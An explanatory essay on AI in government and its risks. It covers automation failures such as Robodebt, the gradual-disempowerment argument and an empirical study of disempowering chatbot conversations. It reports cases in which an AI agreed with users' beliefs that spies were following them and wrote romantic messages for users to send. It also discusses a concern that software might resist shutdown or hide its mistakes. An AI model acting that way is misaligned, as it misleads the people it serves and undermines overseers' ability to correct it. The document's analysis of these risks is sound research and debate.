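The confusion is common because announcing a programme is easy and brings attention straight away. *Can AI replace government jobs?* in The Straits Times quotes a 2025 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which found that governments' AI projects "often remain in pilot phases". A forecaster can avoid most of the confusion by asking how many cases the system finished last month without a member of staff. The answer is zero for Diella's work on tenders, but it would have been in the hundreds or more every month for MiDAS, which hardly anyone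 outside Michigan had heard of.

### Savings counted without errors and appeals

Governments often calculate the saving from automation by multiplying the number of cases by the staff time saved on each. If s is the saving per case, e the increase in the error rate and k the average cost of putting an error right, the saving per case is really

s − e × k

If software saves £20 a case and each extra error costs £500 in appeals, repayment and compensation, the saving disappears once the error rate rises by 4 percentage points. Robodebt's error rate rose by far more than that because the method itself produced the errors.

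The formula also shows that a budget can be misleading, because the government pays only for the errors people challenge. If only half the people with wrong decisions challenge them, the government's accounts break even at 8 points instead of 4. Making appeals harder would improve the figures further while leaving more people with the wrong decision. Robodebt looked affordable while people paid debts they didn't owe, but the government had to pay when they won in court. A forecast of savings should therefore count errors that nobody is likely to appeal, even though they may never appear in the accounts.

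Some governments have announced savings from automation before deciding what to automate. In October 2026 the Dutch government said it would cut about 25,000 jobs and save €3.5 billion a year from 2035, partly through AI. Its plans for using the AI are due in early 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 jobs in AI-led overhaul*. For now the savings figure is a budget target that has not been calculated from what the software can do, though it may turn out to be right.

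### One mistake repeated in every case

A single system repeats its mistakes in every case, whereas the bail magistrates in Harris County each made different ones. Suppose 100 officials decide 100 cases each, and each official has a 5% chance of misunderstanding a rule and getting all her cases wrong. On average 500 of the 10,000 decisions will be wrong, and the chance of more than 1,500 is well below one in a thousand. If one program with the same 5% chance decides all 10,000 cases, the average is still 500, but there is a 5% chance that every decision is wrong and a 95% chance that none are.

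A forecaster who reports only the average will therefore miss the main difference. A series of good years is also weaker evidence that a single system is reliable than that the office is, because a program with a flaw that has not yet come up would likely have the same record. A change in the law or a pandemic may be the first thing to expose the flaw.

Officials are less independent of one another than this example assumes, because they share manuals, managers and courts. The Dutch all-or-nothing rule spread through a whole administration without needing software. Automation spreads such shared errors much faster and more completely, but it can also make them easier to fix. Once somebody admits that averaging is wrong, a program can in principle find everyone it affected, provided the system has kept the right records. New Zealand's benefits ministry had to review about 51,000 files by hand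 to find out whose payments it had wrongly stopped.

The first few complaints are usually the most useful warning, if someone compares them. Officials in Australia and New Zealand dealt with complaints one at a time. Five identical complaints about five caseworkers may be a coincidence, but if all five concern one automated program, the program is probably wrong in thousands of other cases.

### Which cases become famous

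Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefits affair are well known because they were disasters, so anyone who judged automation by them would probably overestimate how often it fails. Suppose governments run 1,000 automated systems, of which 50 fail badly, and journalists and inquiries report on 60% of the failures but only 2% of the systems that work tolerably well. They would report on 30 failures and 19 working systems, so about 61% of the reported systems would be failures, compared with 5% of all systems.

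| | Systems | Publicly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Failed badly | 50 | 30 |
| Worked tolerably | 950 | 19 |

A forecaster can learn from famous cases how automation fails, but not how often. In a hypothetical example, 30 of the 49 known systems failed, or 61%, while the failure rate among all systems was 5%. Nobody knows the real numbers. The Swedish audit is more useful for estimating how often automation fails because it looked at routine systems that had not become national scandals, though three systems in one well-run country are a small sample.

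Publicity can also make failures look rarer than they are. Many probably go unnoticed, especially where the victims are poor or the press isn't free, and governments advertise their successes. The Otago Daily Times' *Another bungle over benefits* reports that New Zealand's prime minister, asked in parliament whether automated decisions and reviews had wrongly cancelled any main benefits, said he was confident they had not. He was soon proved wrong, but the case might not have entered the record if the opposition had not kept asking.

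The published cases probably overstate how often automated systems are too harsh and understate how often they are too generous. People have every reason to complain about a false debt, but they usually keep quiet about money they receive by mistake. MiDAS, for example, became notorious for its wrongful accusations, while its failure to rule on some pandemic fraud attracted much less attention.

One remedy is to choose programmes when they are announced and follow them all, whatever the outcome. This is a good reason to keep following those in Albania, the UAE and New Zealand. Even this sample is biased, though, because these programmes attracted attention by promising so much. A small project with little publicity, such as a tax office automating one form, will probably come closer to its forecast.

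## Whether replacement by AI differs from earlier cases

Robodebt ended because the Australian government still had to obey a court and answer to voters. In the other cases too, software took over some officials' work in a state otherwise run by people. Several writers argue that this makes these cases a poor guide to the future. AI that can do most kinds of work might replace not only clerks but also the taxpayers, soldiers and judges who force a government to correct its mistakes.

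### Why a state serves its citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a detailed version of this argument that doesn't require any AI to rebel or seek power. They start by observing that governments, markets and cultures give people roughly what they want, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly because the systems can't run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think most people underestimate how much this dependence matters because it has always been there.

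A government needs its citizens' taxes, so it gains from educating them and keeping them in work. It needs soldiers and police officers, and risks losing their support if it enrages their families. It also needs officials and judges, who use some discretion when they apply the law. If AI systems earned most of the income that a government taxes, and did most of its policing and paperwork, the government would lose much less by ignoring its citizens. This could happen without anyone planning it, because countries would automate to keep up with their rivals and ministries would automate to save money. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and how to interpret existing ones.

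The economic part of the argument has the same structure. Payments for labour make up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. Firms grow and sell coffee because people want it, and most people can afford it because they earn wages. If AI takes over the work, most people lose that income, and firms have less reason to make what those people want.

Kulveit and colleagues apply ideas from the study of evolution to culture. Ideas and customs compete to spread, and until now they have all needed people to carry them. An idea that badly harmed its followers tended to disappear with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, could grow only by finding converts and have almost died out. AI systems can also create ideas and pass them on, so a harmful idea might keep spreading after it had ruined the people who first believed it.

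The economic step is weaker than it first appears. The Alignment Forum essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* points out that when wages disappear, the income goes to the machines' owners, who by default are people. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. The poorer half of the population earns 20 in wages and owns 2% of the capital, so it receives 20.8. If AI then doubles output to 200 and all of it goes to owners, the poorer half receives 4. Restoring its old income would take a transfer of 16.8, or 8.4% of the new output.

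The country could easily afford to support everyone, so what happens depends on whether the government chooses to. Culture depends on much the same choice, since people who still have money can pay for films, schools and churches that suit them. The argument therefore rests mainly on the claim that a government will stop serving citizens it no longer needs, even if they can still vote.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, predicts that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues agree that the vote may survive but doubt that it would be enough. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income, citizens depend on the state but no longer fund it. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Carvalho adds that industrial countries built welfare states to head off revolution, and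 that an elite with AI and robots would have no reason to support a universal income. He presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility.

Pensioners are some evidence against this view. Few of them still work, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them, partly because so many of them vote. But pensioners live among workers who pay taxes and expect to retire themselves, so their case doesn't show how a government would treat its citizens if hardly any of them worked. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress. A long interruption would certainly delay the problem, but it would be unwise to count on one.

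### What oil states show

The closest historical comparison is with rentier states, whose governments are funded by oil revenue instead of taxes. According to the usual theory, a version of the "resource curse", a ruler with oil money can stay in power without giving people a say by keeping taxes low and handing out jobs and favours.

Haber and Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), argued that earlier studies had confused the effects of oil with those of other lasting differences between countries. An oil-rich country might have a dictator for reasons that go back centuries. They therefore followed countries over time, using data that began in 1800, and found that growing reliance on natural resources was not associated with more authoritarian government. In many versions of the analysis, it was associated with slightly more democracy.

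In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, countries with little or no oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of countries producing at least $500 of oil per person a year.

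They attribute the change to who received the money. Until the late 1960s, a few large Western companies kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, mostly during the 1970s. Most years in the long dataset came before this, and no country produced $100 of oil per person until 1918. An average over two centuries therefore hides the later effect.

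Haber and Menaldo also observed that most of 53 resource-reliant states became more democratic over time. Andersen and Ross reply that this comparison lacks a control group, since countries without oil moved much further towards democracy over the same period. Their argument is stronger, because the effect appeared at about the time the theory predicts. But the end of the Cold War during those years may account for part of the difference, since many of the countries that then became democracies, such as Poland and Hungary, had little oil.

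Even if the resource curse is real, it supports only part of the argument about AI. Andersen and Ross studied whether dictatorships became democracies, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that existing democracies will decay. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Venezuela had been a democracy for four decades before its government became increasingly authoritarian after 1999. Two countries can't settle whether oil weakens existing democracies, but Norway shows that a government can receive large oil revenues and still answer to voters. Citizens of some rich oil monarchies, such as Qatar, also live comfortably without much political power, so people who lose influence don't necessarily lose income.

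Oil also had this effect only when the money reached governments, and AI profits may go elsewhere. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country like Britain that uses AI owned abroad. Revenue from taxes on wages falls, and the profits leave the country as licence fees. A government in that position would be more like an oil producer in 1955 than one in 1985. It would have less money and might need its remaining taxpayers more than before. The comparison with oil wealth fits the United States and China better, although even there companies keep the profits unless the state taxes or seizes them.

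The danger may be greater than the example of oil states suggests, because those states still depend on human soldiers, police officers and clerks. A government with capable AI might not need them.

### Officials who can refuse, leak or face punishment

In August 1991, Communist hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. The coup collapsed within three days. In Beijing two years earlier, General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against protesters. The army court-martialled him and found other commanders who obeyed. Refusal usually works only if many people refuse, or if the order depends on a few people who can't be replaced in time.

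A leak, by contrast, needs only one person. Suppose each official who knows about an abuse has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. If 500 officials know, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. If software does the work and only 20 people supervise it, the chance falls to 18%. A government could therefore remove most of this protection and still truthfully say that it had kept people in charge. Real officials do not act independently, since the same threat can silence all of them, so both figures are probably too high.

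Like people, AI models can refuse requests, and developers already train them to refuse some. But copies of one model tend to behave alike, and a government whose model refused could switch to another or train its own, which would be much easier than replacing 10,000 reluctant police officers.

Software also can't fear punishment as an official can. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, explains that people with authority know before they act that they could lose their career or freedom for misusing it. Engineers can retrain or switch off a system after it does harm, but the prospect of this doesn't restrain the system beforehand. The risk of a lawsuit gives a company's managers a reason to be careful, but it affects the software only through the controls they build. DeBardeleben doesn't want to give software something to lose, because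 it might then resist being switched off or hide its mistakes. He recommends that a system that proposes an action never be the only one that approves and audits it.

One reply is that nobody punishes an autopilot either, and people rightly hold manufacturers and airlines responsible. DeBardeleben partly accepts this, provided that the responsibility leads to controls that work before harm occurs. Many officials also escape punishment, and their power to refuse can do harm. For example, after the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, officials across the South obstructed the ruling for years.

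A hypothetical example shows the combined effect of security forces refusing orders and citizens withholding taxes. A ruler would gain 30 from cancelling an election. His government's revenue is 100, and citizens would respond by withholding half of the tax on their work. If the security forces refused his orders, he would lose office, a further loss of 100. The table gives his expected loss.

| | Work provides 80 of the revenue | Work provides 20 of the revenue |
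|---|---|---|
| 30% chance that the security forces refuse | 40 + 30 = 70 | 10 + 30 = 40 |
| No chance that they refuse | 40 + 0 = 40 | 10 + 0 = 10 |

He cancels the election only if the expected loss is below 30, which happens only when the state has stopped depending on both workers and human security forces. With different numbers, he might cancel it even if the state still depended on one of them. Still, a democracy that automates its economy would be safer if people continued to staff its army and police. Oil money can weaken both protections at once, because it replaces taxes and buys soldiers' loyalty.

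### Whether AI could serve citizens better than officials do

Other writers think leaving officials in charge could be the worse choice. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* describes people as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and argues that aligned AI (AI that reliably does what people want) could govern much better. Bullock, Hammond and Krier argued in 2025 that AI could make official decisions more predictable and less emotional, though they accepted that it might also threaten individual liberty. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi describe this argument and reject it in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

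Some of the evidence favours the optimists. Most bail judges did worse when they overrode an algorithm, and Sweden's automated agencies made routine decisions more cheaply and consistently. But calling a system "aligned" doesn't specify whose wishes it follows. A system that can't be bribed would still serve citizens badly if it carried out a corrupt minister's orders. Farrell and Shalizi quote Dean Ball, who later became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball observed in 2025 that orders get distorted as they pass down an organisation, and predicted that leaders would soon have millions of AI agents ready to obey them. That would help citizens if the leader wanted to fix the benefits system, but it would also remove the people who might object to a bad order.

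The Alignment Forum essay acknowledges much of this danger. It predicts that AI will concentrate power in a few owners, executives and officials, but doubts that those people would lose power too if AI did what they wanted. It roughly guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI are one-tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but ordinary citizens would lose their influence either way.

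The essay also suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests, and predicts that people will have time to respond because the problem would develop slowly. Both ideas are reasonable, but they work best if people act early, because citizens will have less power to demand such a system once the government no longer needs them.

### AI as another kind of bureaucracy

Farrell and Shalizi think much of this debate rests on an imaginary technology. They group large language models with markets, bureaucracies and democracies, all of which help people organise at a scale no one person could grasp. Each does so by simplifying. A price leaves out nearly everything about how someone made a product, and a census category leaves out nearly everything about a person. A language model simplifies an enormous body of training text.

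Simplification benefits some people more than others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few standard grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. But grain elevator owners could mix good grain with worse grain until the mixture barely qualified for the better grade. Farmers knew they were losing money but found it hard to explain how. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to cause similar conflicts, which may be harder to describe because even developers can't fully see what a model leaves out.

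They doubt that AI could replace a bureaucracy, since officials do more than carry out orders. During the Second World War, America's War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones, and no formula could determine the right balance. Officials at every level make smaller choices of this kind. Faster computers don't remove that difficulty. Even Parson's unlimited planner needed people to decide what the economy was for. However, a government could still let AI make these choices, even if it made them badly or in ways that only the government's leaders liked.

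Their other main objection is that statistical models sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones, and may not detect when a case is unusual, whereas an official who meets a strange case can rethink the rule. Many systems have this weakness, but capable models can also detect odd cases and flag them for human help. MiDAS's failure with pandemic fraud came from ordinary programming. Researchers can measure how often models miss unusual cases compared with human officials.

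Farrell and Shalizi also question whether AI will make dictators all-powerful. Junior officials in China have long falsified statistics to please their superiors, and they could write reports to mislead an AI system instead. Repression also stops people from expressing the discontent that a government would need as training data to predict unrest. Farrell and Shalizi tentatively bet that leaders will find AI-assisted bureaucracies harder to control than either enthusiasts or critics expect. If they are right, governments will still need many officials, and a main step in the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* will fail.

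In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades and leave time to adjust, because organisations and laws change slowly however fast AI improves. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it.

Individuals have adopted AI much faster than factories adopted electric motors. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by late 2025, three years after its release. But using a chatbot is very different from handing over an institution's decisions, and the slow progress of Albania's AI minister fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that institutions adopt AI slowly. Their assumption that time leads to adjustment is weaker. Australia and Michigan each introduced a harmful system quickly and took years to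 stop it.

### How institutions might decay from within

Even slow adoption could do harm if it gradually weakened the skills and habits an institution depends on. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025) call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as courts, universities and the press. Hendrix (2026) writes in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* that the two law professors think AI usually does this damage when it works as intended rather than when it is misused.

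Paul Horwitz sets out their three charges in a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work. The first is that AI erodes expertise, because people learn a profession slowly, by doing the work alongside those who already know it. The second is that it short-circuits decisions by removing the points where people would have stopped to reflect or argue. The third is that it isolates people, who get used to software that adapts to them and lose patience with colleagues, rules and institutional roles.

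The damage to expertise could go unnoticed for years. Suppose an office has 20 senior caseworkers and five juniors. One senior retires each year, and the most experienced junior takes her place. The office then gives the juniors' routine work to software and stops hiring juniors.

| Years after hiring stops | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 | 15 |
| 15 | 0 | 10 |

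Reviewers looking at the office after five years would find lower costs and as many experts as before. They would notice the problem only if they also counted the juniors. This example assumes that people can learn only by doing routine work, but an office might train them better with simulated cases and an AI tutor. Hartzog and Silbey's charge is therefore plausible, but whether it holds depends on what institutions do with the time they save.

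The evidence on decisions is mixed. MiDAS's automatic fraud findings support the concern that automated systems miss problems. Organisations without human interpreters may also fail to notice changes around them, according to a theoretical study Logothetis describes in *AI risks turning organizations into self-serving organisms if humans removed*. But people miss problems too, as New Zealand's benefits officials did with the heating payments.

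Andrew Perlman, a law school dean, argues that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with institutions as they should be, whereas many people with a legal problem can't afford a lawyer. For those people, imperfect help from software may be better than none. (Perlman disclosed that Claude had helped him draft his reply.) Horwitz sympathises more with Hartzog and Silbey but suspects that AI is speeding up a decline in trust in institutions that began years earlier. If so, simply comparing institutions before and after AI would overstate the harm it caused.

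### Disempowerment in real conversations

Claims that AI isolates people and fears that it will distort culture are partly about individuals, so researchers can look for signs of both in how people use AI. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025 in *Who's in Charge?*. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

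The researchers looked for conversations that could lead someone to believe something false, to adopt a moral judgement that wasn't really their own, or to act against their own values. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model removed clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

| Finding | Share of conversations |
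|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | under 1% |

In the severe cases, the AI agreed with users who believed that spies were following them, or wrote whole romantic exchanges for users to copy. Some users later regretted the messages they had sent, and one wrote "it wasn't me". Severe cases were rare, but at 100 million conversations a day, the first rate in the table would mean 76,000 severe cases a day.

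The exact rates are uncertain. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that always answered "mild" would be off by more than one level only on severe cases. Rare events are also easy to overcount. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the first figure. The study may also have missed some harm, because people who act on bad advice often don't return to say so, and it could not track people across conversations.

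The study also lacks a counterfactual. Someone who asks Claude whether to leave her husband might otherwise have asked a friend, a priest or an astrologer, and nobody knows whether their advice would have distorted her judgement more than Claude's. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, worrying patterns became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was because the models, the users or the kinds of people giving ratings had changed.

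Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favourably than average. This gives some support to the fear that companies competing to please people will distort culture, because harmful products may also be popular. But users gave below-average ratings to conversations in which they showed signs of having acted against their own values, so they do notice some of the harm. These ratings are direct evidence about individual users but only weak evidence about institutions, because they don't measure whether governments have become less responsive.

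### Designing institutions for AI agents

If AI agents run parts of institutions, the rules they work under will matter as well as the models. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) draws seven principles from research on human institutions. Agents that benefit from shared work should contribute to it. Those with authority should have to justify their decisions and face appeals. Conflicting jobs should go to different agents. Agents should judge independently before they compare answers, and the institution should reward those that find mistakes. People should set the goals and revise the rules when they see the results.

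Törnberg applies these principles to science, where AI agents can write papers much faster than anyone can check them. For example, agents could earn the right to submit a paper by reviewing other papers, although they might then write quick, careless reviews. He also wants reviewers to run on different models. If two independent reviewers each miss 10% of errors, only 1% will get past both. But two copies of the same model may miss the same errors, in which case 10% will still get through.

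The town's housing-benefit office could use several of these ideas. An agent from one developer could draft a decision and an agent from another could check it. People could hear appeals, and councillors could set the aims. This would also satisfy DeBardeleben's rule about separate approval. It would not bring back the hundreds of officials who might have leaked an abuse, so the council would need another protection, such as records that outsiders can inspect.

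Törnberg wants researchers to test such rules by changing them while keeping the agents the same, much as Rehm did with the simulated lake. He has set up MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI researchers, but reports no results yet. Rules may also need retesting whenever the supplier changes the model. Researchers can test whether agents keep to the goals people give them, but experiments can't settle whether those people had the right to choose the goals.

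### What would count against each view by 2031

These positions are easier to judge if their supporters say what would change their minds. The suggested tests below could be checked by the end of 2031.

| View | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| States will neglect citizens they no longer need (Kulveit and colleagues) | In democracies where the share of taxes from work has fallen sharply, support for poorer people has held up and governments still lose elections as often as elsewhere |
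| AI destroys civic institutions (Hartzog and Silbey) | In courts and universities that adopted AI early, new staff perform as well without it as those at late adopters, and public trust has fallen no further |
| Software can't replace accountable officials (DeBardeleben) | Automated agencies expose and correct abuses as fast as similar agencies staffed by people, without relying on anyone's fear of punishment |
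| AI could serve citizens better than officials do (*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*) | When agencies assign cases at random to AI or to officials, AI makes more errors or favours the government more |
| AI can't replace bureaucracy (Farrell and Shalizi) | A large agency runs for two years with a tenth of its former staff, and independent auditors find no decline in how it handles unusual cases or conflicting aims |
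| Adoption will be slow enough to allow adjustment (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Several large countries let AI agents decide most benefit claims without human review |
| Well-designed rules can keep groups of AI agents accountable (Törnberg) | In repeated experiments, changing the rules makes little difference, or agents soon find ways around them |

The first test works only if AI has taken over a large share of paid work in some democracies by 2031. If it hasn't, the good health of those democracies will be weak evidence about whether Kulveit and colleagues are right. Five years may also be too short to test Hartzog and Silbey's view, since the office that stopped hiring juniors still had all 20 of its experts after five years. It would help to start testing new staff now, before most of them have trained with AI.
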